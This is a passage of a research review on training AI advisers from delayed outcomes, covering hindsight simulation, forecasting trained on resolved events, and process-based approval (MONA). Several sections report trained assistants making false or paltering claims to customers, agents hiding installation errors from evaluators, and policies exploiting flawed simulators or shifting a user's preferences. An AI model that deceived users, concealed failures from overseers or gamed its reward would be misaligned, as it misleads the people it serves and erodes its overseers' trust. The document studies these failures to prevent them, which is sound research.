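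The low ratings in the last column are weaker evidence than they seem. The classifier used expressions of regret as one sign that a distorted action or value judgment had happened, and people who express regret tend to give a thumbs down. The column omits users who regretted a message but never returned to say so. The study also compares different conversations, whereas a direct test would ask the same people to rate the same advice twice. Anthropic adds that users who leave feedback may not be typical, and that their feedback probably over-represents very good and very bad experiences.

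Collecting delayed ratings on a useful scale would require contacting people again, as Luettgau and colleagues did in their trial, because a developer could not rely on users coming back to complain. Sharma and colleagues found that only 0.018% of a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations contained signs of distorted actions that had already happened.

### Judging the decision instead of the result

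Asking raters to ignore how things turned out, and to judge only whether the advice was sensible given what the adviser knew, does little by itself to solve these problems. Fischhoff's students could not set aside an ending when he asked them to, and many people in the heart-operation study were influenced by the result even though they said it should not matter. Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that had tried to reduce it.

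Hiding the result is more reliable, since raters cannot react to something they do not know. It removes hindsight bias, outcome bias and luck, but raters must again forecast the result, which waiting was supposed to make unnecessary. This matters little in the heart case, because the risk of death is known to be 8%. Nobody has such a figure for a particular career change, so a rater who cannot see the result has to guess the odds, and a persuasive answer can influence that guess.

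The client who took the advice cannot forget the result, so a rater who does not know it has to be someone else. An outsider has not been influenced by the advice and does not rely on the client's memory. But an outsider knows less about what the client values, and may rate a poor decision highly because the adviser explained it well.

A compromise is to show raters how similar advice turned out for many people. If 40 of 50 clients were still in their new jobs after a year, that result depends much less on luck than one client's outcome does, and it still replaces part of the rater's forecast with evidence. However, 50 comparable clients may be hard to find, and those who followed the advice may have differed from those who did not. Recording such results without asking for ratings would avoid raters' errors, but someone would still have to decide how much each result matters.

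Hiding the result seems better when the odds are well known. For most personal advice the odds aren't well known, so the result is probably worth showing, unless the advice could have changed the client's standards for judging it.

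## Simulating hindsight before asking for a rating

Liang and colleagues developed a training method called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), in which the evaluator rates advice after seeing a simulated result. They first described it in 2025 and published it in *Findings of ACL* in July 2026.

### From advice to rating

The main experiment takes place in a simulated online shop. A customer needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution, and the shop offers three televisions. The assistant usually knows their features, while the customer knows at most their prices. Each training example comes from four steps:

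1. The customer asks the assistant about the televisions.
2. The customer buys one of them or leaves without buying.
3. The customer learns the consequence, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution.
4. After doing the same at a second shop, the customer says which assistant gave the better service.

Ordinary RLHF skips the third step. The language model Llama-3.1-70B generates the customer's questions, purchases and verdicts. Liang and colleagues train the assistant on these verdicts in one of two ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains it against a reward model fitted to the verdicts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on the verdicts without a separate reward model.

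Unlike most real clients, a simulated customer can follow both advisers and compare the results. The developer also decides how much the customer finds out. Partial hindsight covers only the item the customer bought, while oracle hindsight also covers the items they did not buy.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues describe what happens after the conversation as a series of steps. At step t, the user is in situation sₜ, takes action aₜ and receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ). The user's internal state zₜ includes their beliefs. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. For a user who judges the advice at step k, the two values are:

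foresight value = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], summed from t = k to k + N, with each sₜ drawn from P(sₜ | zₜ)

hindsight value = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], summed from t = 0 to k, with each sₜ₊₁ drawn from W(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

E means the expected value, P is the user's own forecast, and W is how the world responds to what the user does. Because P depends on the user's beliefs, an assistant can raise the foresight value just by making the user optimistic. W does not depend on those beliefs, so the assistant's words can affect the hindsight value only by changing what the user does.

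A theorem in the paper's appendix limits how far a user who has seen N steps can be from one who has seen everything. It assumes that rewards always lie between r_min and r_max. It also assumes that the user is "Boltzmann-rational", which means that they choose between two courses of events by the Bradley–Terry formula, with total reward as the score and a number β for how consistently they choose. If the total rewards differ by ΔR, the probability of choosing the first lies between the two values of

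1 / [1 + exp(−β(ΔR ± m))], where m = γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

The margin m is the most that the unseen future could change the difference. The largest difference possible over all time is (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ), so m is a fraction γ^(N+1) of it:

| Steps seen (N) | Margin when γ = 0.9 | Margin when γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 31% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 60% |

A short simulation covers most of the reward or disappointment from a television, because it comes early. With a pension plan, γ is close to 1, so the theorem guarantees little until the simulation has covered decades.

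The theorem covers only rewards that have not arrived yet. The paper's definition of hindsight value assumes that users add up past rewards correctly, so it leaves out hindsight bias, outcome bias and faulty memory. It also assumes that the user's preferences stay constant, so it does not apply to someone like Bob, whose preferences the AI changed. The formula has no term for a simulator's mistakes because W is the real world.

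### What the assistants learned

Liang and colleagues trained two small assistants, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 comparisons each and tested them on 1,200 new scenarios. The shop sold ten kinds of product with eight features each, and the assistant's information sometimes left a feature unspecified.

They measured the customer's true utility on a scale from −1 to 1. Buying an item without the required feature scores −1, buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item with the feature scores 1. For customers who also want a low price, the score for a suitable item is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price they paid. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction ratings converted to the same scale.

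| Feedback used in training | Method | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Immediate | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought an item without the feature they needed. On average, customers would have done better to buy nothing. With partial hindsight, utility became positive but was still low at 0.18, partly because the best possible score is 0 in scenarios with no suitable item. The abstract of the 2026 version reports that RLHS also improved on RLHF in restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses.

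In *Machine Bullshit*, the same group (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the assistants trained on immediate feedback more closely by controlling what the assistant knew about the cheapest item. When it had no information about the required feature, Llama-3-8B claimed that the item had it in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterwards. When it had information that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. After training, the model's claims depended much less on its beliefs, which the researchers estimated from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. The model did not seem to have become less well informed.

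Some of the misleading statements were true. A seller can mention a fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risk, a tactic called paltering. Holding three other misleading tactics fixed, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 points of customer utility before training and 0.89 points after. An evaluator who checked only whether each sentence was accurate would miss paltering. The follow-up did not test hindsight training again, so it is stronger evidence for the problem than for hindsight training as a solution.

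### The test with people

Liang and colleagues tested the assistants with 200 human participants in ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a Llama-3-8B assistant trained on immediate feedback, and ten used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the item. The researchers counted returns as regret.

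| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The assistants received nearly the same first ratings. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, these ratings also had no significant correlation with true utility. The same people rated the same advice twice, which allows a direct comparison that Sharma and colleagues' thumbs-up data could not provide. Their rating of the misleading assistant dropped by more than a point the second time.

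The difference in utility is large, but participants chose from prepared questions and received answers generated in advance. The study therefore compares ten sets of answers from each assistant, and its 200 participants provide less independent evidence than 200 separate conversations would. Participants also differed from people seeking career advice in two ways. They learned the outcome within a session of about five minutes, so they had no time to forget the advice, and the researchers had told them exactly what they needed.

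Another study checked whether the simulated customer behaved like real ones. Thirty people judged each of ten training scenarios, and the model's preferred shop matched the majority's choice every time. Its purchases and other actions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten are encouraging, but if the true rate of agreement were only 74%, a perfect result would still occur about 5% of the time. Majority votes also don't show how much individuals disagreed.

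The effects of training carried over to tasks unrelated to shopping. The HaluEval benchmark measures how well a model recognizes made-up information in a text. On its question-answering part, Llama-3-8B scored 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback and 58% after RLHS. For summaries, the scores were 58%, 51% and 60%. The harm from immediate feedback is clearer than the benefit from hindsight, since RLHS raised the original model's scores by only one to four points across the benchmark's three parts.

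### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Partial hindsight also left customers open to another kind of deception. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model and got a utility of 770/950 = 0.81. With partial hindsight, such a customer would learn that the racks were adjustable and have no reason to complain, whereas oracle hindsight would have revealed the cheaper model.

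An earlier theory explains this failure. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed training in which the AI system sees everything that happens but the evaluator sees only part of it. The evaluator fills in the rest from their own beliefs. Standard RLHF then trains the policy to maximise apparent reward, the reward that the evaluator expects given what they saw. For each course of events, Lang and colleagues define two errors:

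overestimation = max(0, apparent reward − true reward)

underestimation = max(0, true reward − apparent reward)

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an AI agent that installs software while the evaluator reads only a log. The agent can attempt a difficult installation with a command that hides error messages. If the log contains no message, the evaluator does not know whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. An evaluator who is not suspicious enough will prefer a log with no message to one with an error, and training will teach the agent to hide errors. This is deceptive inflation because the agent increases both the average overestimation and the apparent reward compared with the best policy.

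Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can print a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator takes silence to mean that the agent skipped the task, training will favour the long log. This is overjustification, in which the agent accepts a lower true reward so that the evaluator underestimates it less. A doctoral student does something similar by spending a whole meeting proving how hard they worked, with no time left to plan the next steps.

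Their main theorem assumes that each situation always produces the same observation. It compares a policy that maximises apparent reward but is not truly optimal with a truly optimal policy that does not maximise apparent reward. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. More ratings do not help, since the theorem already assumes unlimited comparisons.

Knowing what evaluators believe helps only sometimes. In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version given the evaluator's exact beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. This version can fail because two outcomes can look identical to the evaluator. Ratings then show only how much the evaluator values the average of the two, and no algorithm can separate them without further information.

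Liang and colleagues distinguish their problem, in which users misjudge the future, from Lang's, in which evaluators lack information about what has already happened. The dishwasher example shows that solving the first problem can leave the second in place, and real hindsight is nearly always partial too.

### Do the simulator's mistakes matter?

Liang and colleagues claim in the 2026 abstract that their theoretical result holds even when the outcomes are simulated by the AI's own world model, meaning the way it predicts what will happen. The argument is that hindsight separates the rating from predictions that the assistant can influence. If the simulator makes the same mistakes whatever the assistant says, the assistant gains nothing by misleading the evaluator.

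This argument holds for two assistants that lead the user to the same action. Suppose an evening class is worth 6 points to a student, and an online course is worth only 5 because many online students drop out. The simulated students rarely drop out, so the simulator scores the online course at 7. One assistant recommends the online course honestly, and another exaggerates its benefits. The student enrols either way, so both assistants get 7 points and exaggerating brings no extra reward.

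But an assistant that recommends the evening class earns only 6. Training will therefore favour the online course, even though it is worse for the student. If T(a) is the true value of an action and b(a) is the simulator's bias for that action, the difference in reward between recommending a and a′ is

T(a) − T(a′) + b(a) − b(a′)

In the example, this is 5 − 6 + 2 − 0 = 1. Averaging many simulated futures would not remove the 2 points of bias. The policy can gain these points without deceiving anyone, by recommending the online course using only true statements. Simulated hindsight should therefore remove the reward for misleading the rater, but not for steering users towards options that the simulator consistently overrates. This is an inference from the formulas, and the shopping experiments do not test it.

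They could hardly have tested it, because the system told simulated customers the truth about the item they had bought, so the simulator could not overrate a television's resolution, for example. One experiment did replace Llama-3.1-70B with the assistant's own, much weaker model. With PPO, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. This is good evidence that a crude simulation can be better than none. But if those customers also received true product information, the weaker model's errors were mostly about how people shop and rate, not about which products serve them well.

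The assumption that the simulator's mistakes are independent of the assistant's words may also fail. A language model that simulates the results of career advice would probably receive the advice as input, and confident advice might lead it to generate a better outcome. In the paper's formula for hindsight value, the next situation depends only on the current situation and the user's action, but the pseudocode also gives the simulator the user's latest observation, the first of which is the assistant's answer.

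*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) gives a clear example of policies exploiting a simulator. It describes simulators built from 10,000 rows of recorded data on a walking robot that never fell. The simulators accurately predicted recordings outside their training data. When the researchers trained walking policies inside the simulators that used a single network, at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes ended in a fall. In physics tests, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. The policies had moved into situations far from the training data, where the simulators still predicted successful walking. A simulator of career changes built mainly from success stories could have the same weakness.

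Such weaknesses are probably hard to rule out. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better. It proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, unless the simulator ranks all policies correctly or ranks them all equally. The result does not show how much harm a reversed pair would do or whether training would find it. But it makes it unlikely that a simulator's errors are harmless just because the assistant's words do not cause them.

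### Simulated users and real ones

The simulated user, like the simulated world, can be biased. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 customer-service tasks carried out with an AI agent. The simulated users were too cooperative and gave higher ratings than people did. GPT-5.1, for example, overestimated the agent's overall score by 18% of the rating scale.

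If simulated users were equally generous to every answer, the error would cancel out when answers were compared. But when the agent made a mistake, simulated users also tended to change course quietly, whereas people pushed back. If their ratings are similarly forgiving, the ratings will favour answers that contain mistakes. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found errors that varied with the difficulty of the task, so they cannot all cancel. Compared with tests on people in the US, tests with simulated users underestimated agents' success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

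Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much such errors harm training. They trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. AI judges scored each whole conversation without simulating its consequences. One simulated user was a language model told to act like a person, and another was the same model after further training on real users' messages. In a user study, 283 participants then compared the resulting assistants.

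The assistant trained with the role-playing model earned higher rewards during training, but people preferred it to the original assistant only 51% of the time, compared with 58% for the assistant trained with the more realistic user. Errors in the simulator cancelled the benefit of training but did not make the assistant worse. On a separate benchmark, realism mattered most for open-ended work such as creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics and coding. Personal advice is probably more like the open-ended work.

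Liang and colleagues expect RLHS to improve as AI models become more capable, because better world models should generate more realistic consequences. That seems plausible for facts about products, but the evidence is less encouraging for simulated people. Zhou and colleagues found that generally more capable models did not reliably imitate users better, and Suh and colleagues found that larger role-playing models did not produce better assistants. Larger models did help when they had been trained on real users' messages.

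Comparing simulated ratings with real ones can reveal some of these errors. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) measures how closely simulated users' rankings of 4,000 real conversations match those of the real users. A good overall match would not be enough for training, because a simulator could rank most conversations correctly and still overrate one kind of recommendation, and a policy could exploit that single error. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) therefore proposes training the simulator against an adversarial policy, so that accuracy matters most where a policy would exploit mistakes.

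### Biased evaluators and distant consequences

Even with a perfect simulator, evaluators would still have hindsight bias and outcome bias. Showing them many simulated futures instead of one would reduce the effect of luck, but not the extra penalty they give to visible failures. Liang and colleagues note that people with different preferences and attitudes to risk may value the same outcome differently, and suggest simulating consequences for individual users.

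The theorem is a reason to simulate as many steps as possible, but a simulator can make a new mistake at every step, so long simulations are more likely to go wrong. If each simulated year has a 95% chance of being realistic, independently of the others, only 21% of 30-year simulations will be realistic throughout. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a "safe horizon", a number of steps within which a simulator cannot reverse any ranking by more than a chosen amount. For pension advice, the safe horizon could be much shorter than the time needed to see whether the advice was good.

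Some researchers simulate distant consequences anyway. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) uses language models to project how advice might affect society, such as what an economic policy would do to employment, and uses the projections to improve the advice. The improved answers won 70% of comparisons with the strongest alternative on existing safety benchmarks. These benchmarks do not show whether the projections were right, because nobody carried out the policies and measured employment afterwards. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for collecting evaluations from real users as their views change over time, which requires waiting but does not depend on a simulator's predictions.

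## Training on recorded outcomes instead of ratings

A developer can avoid the errors in late ratings by training on recorded outcomes instead. For example, a year after the policy gives career advice, the developer can record whether each client still has the new job and reward the policy for good results. Because nobody rates the advice, hindsight bias, outcome bias and faulty memory cannot distort the target. The approach works best in forecasting, where the recorded event is exactly what the model has to predict.

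### Scoring a forecast

A forecasting model gives a probability p that an event will happen, such as a central bank raising interest rates by June. In June the outcome is known, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score of the forecast is (p − y)². Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Let q be the true probability, given the evidence available at the time. The loss is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so its average is

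q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) comes from luck and is the same for every forecast. The term (p − q)² is zero only when p = q, so forecasting the true probability gives the lowest expected loss. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. The log score, the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper.

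A single outcome can still favour the wrong forecast. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and one model answers 70% while another answers 90%. The overconfident model has a lower squared error if the event happens (0.01 against 0.09), but a much higher one if it doesn't (0.81 against 0.49). On average, its squared error is 0.25, against 0.21 for the accurate model. Over 100 independent questions like this, the accurate model has the lower total error about 98% of the time. Luck in single outcomes is therefore random error, which averages out over many questions.

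Whether training on outcomes teaches a model to report accurate probabilities depends on the scoring rule. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the loss is the distance between the model's stated probability and the outcome, recorded as 1 or 0. Answering 70% would give an average loss of 0.42 and answering 100% only 0.30, so training would teach the model to claim certainty. Rewarding only correct answers causes a similar problem. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles. When they rewarded accuracy alone, the model's stated confidence became so unreliable that it scored worse than if it had always reported zero confidence.

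### Models trained on resolved events

Instead of waiting for new events, developers can use events that happened after the model's original training data ends, and show the model only news from before a chosen date.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the outcomes of 10,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket and 100,000 generated questions, using the Brier score as the reward. On 1,265 later questions, the model's Brier score was 0.190 (lower is better). This was better than OpenAI's much larger o1 (0.202) but well behind Polymarket's own prices (0.151).

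They also measured calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the stated probability and how often the events happened, across groups of forecasts with similar stated probabilities.

Two follow-up papers come from largely the same group. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) generated both the questions and the answers automatically from news. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared five proper scoring rules as rewards. The test questions differ between studies, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

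| Study | Training questions | Brier score before → after | ECE before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* | 110,000 | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 |
| *Future-as-Label* | 5,120 | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (log score) | 7,076 | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.043 |

In the comparison of scoring rules, training with the Brier score gave almost the same accuracy as training with the log score, but the errors differed in structure. The researchers estimated how much of each model's improvement came from less bias, less noise and better use of relevant information. The Brier-trained model gained most from information, and the log-trained model was the least noisy. The pattern held when they repeated both runs with three random seeds. Two rules that reward honesty equally can therefore lead to different errors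 after limited training.

Newer systems also learn to find their own evidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a model to search dated news and forecast each event on several dates. On questions with several possible answers, training improved its Brier score (0 is best, 2 is worst) from 0.731 to 0.626. To find out why, they gave the same readers the articles the model had collected before and after training. The articles collected after training improved the readers' scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the original, so most of the gain came from turning evidence into better probabilities.

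In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues trained a searching model on 2,113 Polymarket questions and reduced its ECE from 0.185 to 0.128. Its Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, a much more expensive model. Despite its better calibration, the trained model did slightly worse than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.25, and much worse than the market's prices, which scored 0.189. The questions were hard, since the researchers had excluded those on which the market was nearly certain.

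### How training can turn luck into bias

Luck averages out only if there are enough questions. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested this with arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. Levy trained one model on the correct answers and another on random results of either 0 or 100, using the correct answer as the percentage chance of getting 100. After 512 examples, the first model got about 75% of problems right and the second about 65%. A model rewarded only for using the right format got 67.5%, so training on so few random results seemed to be worse than giving no feedback on the answers at all.

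Levy then used Polymarket prices as the target instead of real outcomes, and training went much better. A price contains almost none of the luck in a single outcome, but it may be biased. If an event's true probability is 70%, a single outcome has a mean squared error of 0.21 as an estimate of that probability, while a price that is 5 percentage points off has a squared error of 0.0025. With more than 84 comparable, independent questions, however, the average outcome becomes the better target, because adding questions reduces its error but doesn't remove the price's bias.

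In a later post, *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, Levy reports that he went back to training on real outcomes, with larger models and better search tools. Training on prices had quickly improved forecasts on heavily traded questions but generalised poorly to others. Levy suspects the model had learned to look up other people's forecasts instead of reasoning.

The learning algorithm may have caused part of the trouble with outcomes in Levy's thesis. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model answer the same question several times and reinforces answers that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each score by the standard deviation within the group. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division makes forecasts overconfident.

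Suppose the model's forecasts of a likely event cluster around 80%. If the event fails to happen, their Brier scores differ widely, and dividing by the large standard deviation shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. If the event happens, their scores differ little, and the division enlarges the reward for overconfidence. From the formula that Ye and colleagues derive, the model learns as if the odds of the event were

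[q / (1 − q)] × (σ₀ / σ₁)

where σ₁ is the standard deviation of the scores when the event happens and σ₀ when it does not. For forecasts close to p, the ratio σ₀ / σ₁ is about p / (1 − p). If p and q are both 80%, the odds become 4 × 4 = 16, equivalent to a probability of 94%. Once the forecasts reach 94%, the odds become 4 × 16 = 64, or 98%, and so on towards certainty.

In a simulation by Bereket and Leskovec, forecasts did move to the most extreme values available. When they trained a language model to predict the results of real gene experiments, standard GRPO produced an ECE of 0.29, compared with 0.04 without the division. Accuracy was almost the same (67% and 68%), so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The outcomes contained only random error, which the algorithm turned into systematic error. Several later forecasting systems leave out the division.

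### When the record differs from the true value

A proper scoring rule rewards a model for predicting whatever outcome the developer records. If that outcome is the true value T plus a bias b(x), a perfectly trained model's predictions will still include the bias.

Mistakes in the record can cause systematic error, as defined here, even in forecasting. *Future-as-Label* used a separate language model to read later news and decide whether each event had happened. The paper argues that this model's mistakes are only noise because it never saw the forecasts. That keeps the forecaster from influencing the record, but the mistakes can still be systematic. If the separate model overlooks a tenth of the events that happened in countries with little news coverage, events there with a true probability of 60% will appear to happen 54% of the time, and a well-trained forecaster will learn to answer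 54%.

The choice of what to record can do more damage. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied software that US health systems used to choose chronically ill patients for extra help, including access to specially trained nurses and more primary-care visits (Scientific American, *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*). The designers used past health-care spending as a measure of medical need. Less money is spent on Black patients, partly because they have less access to care, so the software underestimated how ill they were.

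Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, correcting this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed the disparity. If one of two equally ill patients can obtain $10,000 of care and the other only $7,000, a perfect prediction of cost still ranks the second as less in need.

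Career advice has the same difficulty. Salary after a year is easy to record, but a policy trained on it would recommend well-paid jobs that clients hate. Levy proposes training models to predict what users will be happy with after following advice, and included questions such as "If I do X, will I regret it?" in the later training runs. The recorded outcome for such a question is again a delayed judgment. If 60% of clients will say they are glad they moved but only 50% will be better off, a proper scoring rule trains the model to answer 60%.

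### Advice that nobody followed

An event's outcome can be recorded regardless of what the model predicted, but the result of advice can be observed only if someone follows it. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes the same problem in bail decisions, where courts see whether defendants return only if judges release them. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, about a quarter of the people who had discussed a problem with the chatbot did not report following its advice, and their outcomes are weak evidence of how good that advice was.

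Suppose a policy advises 100 clients to retrain as nurses. Forty do so, and 30 of them succeed. The other 60 have less support at home and stay in their old jobs, but 24 of them would have succeeded if they had retrained. The recorded success rate is 75%, while the rate for all 100 clients would have been 54%. A policy trained on the record will overestimate new clients' chances of success, and recording thousands more results will not help if the same kinds of people follow the advice. The developer could compare clients with similar support at home, but only if someone had recorded that support.

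The policy's own choices can make the gap worse. If a course works for 60% of clients, there is a 6.4% chance that it fails for the first three. If the policy then stops recommending the course, it collects no more results that could correct its mistake. If the first three clients succeed instead, the policy keeps recommending the course, and further results soon correct the overestimate. Occasionally recommending options that look worse would solve this, though some clients would do worse as a result.

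Selection affects forecasting data too. Suppose 100 questions ask whether something will happen within a year, and the answer will be "yes" for 30 of them. After six months, about 15 have resolved, all of them "yes", because no question can resolve "no" before its deadline. A model trained only on the resolved questions would learn to overestimate how often events happen. Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem in their test set by including only questions whose original deadline had passed.

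### Outcomes that arrive after the world has changed

Suppose 80% of people who finished a programming course two years ago found a job, but only 50% of current students will. A policy trained on the old results will overrate the course for every client. More records from the same period cannot remove this error. The same chance events can also affect many of those records, since one recession can ruin many career changes at once.

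Developers can use outcomes that arrive sooner, such as whether the client finds a job within three months, but this favours advice that works quickly over advice that takes years to work. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains forecasting agents on a continuous stream of new questions, which keeps the outcomes recent but limits the questions to events that resolve fairly soon.

Newer models may have read about the events in old forecasting questions during their original training, so they can remember the answer instead of predicting it. Chandak and colleagues also found that news outlets report some events late, so the answer can appear in articles dated before the outcome supposedly occurred. More than 40% of the questions selected by their first filters contained the answer in their own text. Training without removing such leaks made the model worse at forecasting.

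### Rewarding steps instead of results

Rewarding results can reinforce bad reasoning that happened to succeed. On a yes-or-no question, a model that reasons badly still has about a 50% chance of being right. This luck averages out over many questions, but a flawed method that reliably gives correct answers on the training questions may persist after training and fail on other questions.

The alternative is process feedback, in which people judge each step of the work. In an early comparison, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues measured both wrong final answers and mistakes in the reasoning. Rewarding final answers was enough to get answers right and needed fewer human labels, but getting the reasoning right required process feedback or a model that imitated it. The researchers recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete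 measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise.

Feedback on each step can also be far more informative than feedback on the final result. Suppose a plan has ten yes-or-no decisions and succeeds only if all ten are right. A learner who sees only the final result may have to try all 1,024 combinations, whereas one who gets feedback on each decision needs at most ten corrections. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that this gap is exponential in some tasks, though not all.

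Process feedback brings back immediate judgments and their errors. A person who approves one step of a career plan has to forecast where it will lead. If training adds up the rewards for all the steps, the policy can still increase its total reward by taking an early step that makes later rewards easier to get. A coaching system might first persuade a client to set very easy goals, then receive praise each week when the client meets them.

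Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which Farquhar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MONA*, is meant to prevent such schemes. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy to choose the action at step t that maximises

r(t) + γ r(t + 1) + γ² r(t + 2) + …

where r(t) is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. MONA replaces all the later rewards with a single term:

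r(t) + approval(t)

The approval is an overseer's estimate, made before the results are known, of how much the action improves future prospects. The policy can still learn to follow a long plan, but only if the overseer expects each step to be useful.

Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob, who becomes a conspiracy theorist after the AI shows him one conspiracy theory, shows the difference. If training adds up Bob's reactions at the time of each showing, three showings earn the AI 100 points, because the first earns −100 and the next two earn +100 each. Under MONA, the first showing earns −100 plus the overseer's approval, and Bob's later enthusiasm does not count towards it. An overseer who foresees the change in Bob will disapprove, so the AI has no incentive to show him the first theory. But if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, each showing would earn +100 immediately, and only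 strong disapproval from the overseer could prevent it.

| What training rewards | Luck in the results | Errors in people's forecasts | Early steps that make later rewards easier to get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final results | Adds random error | Not in the target | Reinforced |
| Ratings of steps, added up | Mostly avoided | In the target | Reinforced |
| Immediate reward plus advance approval (MONA) | Mostly avoided | In the target | Reinforced only if the overseer approves |

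Training with MONA therefore keeps the errors that waiting for outcomes was supposed to remove. An overseer who wrongly expects most online students to finish their courses will approve online courses every time. The policy could also learn to describe a poor step persuasively enough to win approval. *MONA* presents this as worthwhile because cheating within a single step should be easier to deal with than cheating spread over many steps. That seems right when the overseer can understand each step, but the overseer will not approve a good plan they do not understand.

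A developer could reduce the overseer's errors by supplying forecasts from a model trained on resolved outcomes, such as the probability that a particular client will finish an online course. The policy would still gain nothing from manipulating later results. However, if the forecasting model had been trained only on clients who chose to enrol, its forecasts would be too optimistic, and so would the overseer's judgments.

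## Fitting a model to judgments: which errors average out

A reward model fitted to delayed ratings combines what thousands of clients said about similar advice, so it can remove random error even if each client rated only one answer. It can learn the clients' shared biases in the same way.

### Scores

Suppose the model gives an answer with features x the score f(x), and training minimises the average squared difference between f(x) and the rating J = T + b(x) + e. As before, the random error e contributes only its variance, so the average loss is

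(f(x) − T − b(x))² + σ²

where T is the average true value of answers with those features. The score does not affect σ², and the first term is zero when f(x) = T + b(x). As the data grow, the fitted score therefore tends to the true value plus the whole bias.

Suppose each client rates one recommendation, half of the recommendations are confidently worded, and clients rate those 0.5 points too high. Ratings of equally good recommendations otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. The model's estimate of how much confident wording raises ratings then has a standard error of 0.2 points with 100 clients and 0.02 points with 10,000. The extra ratings make the estimate more precise but don't reduce the bias.

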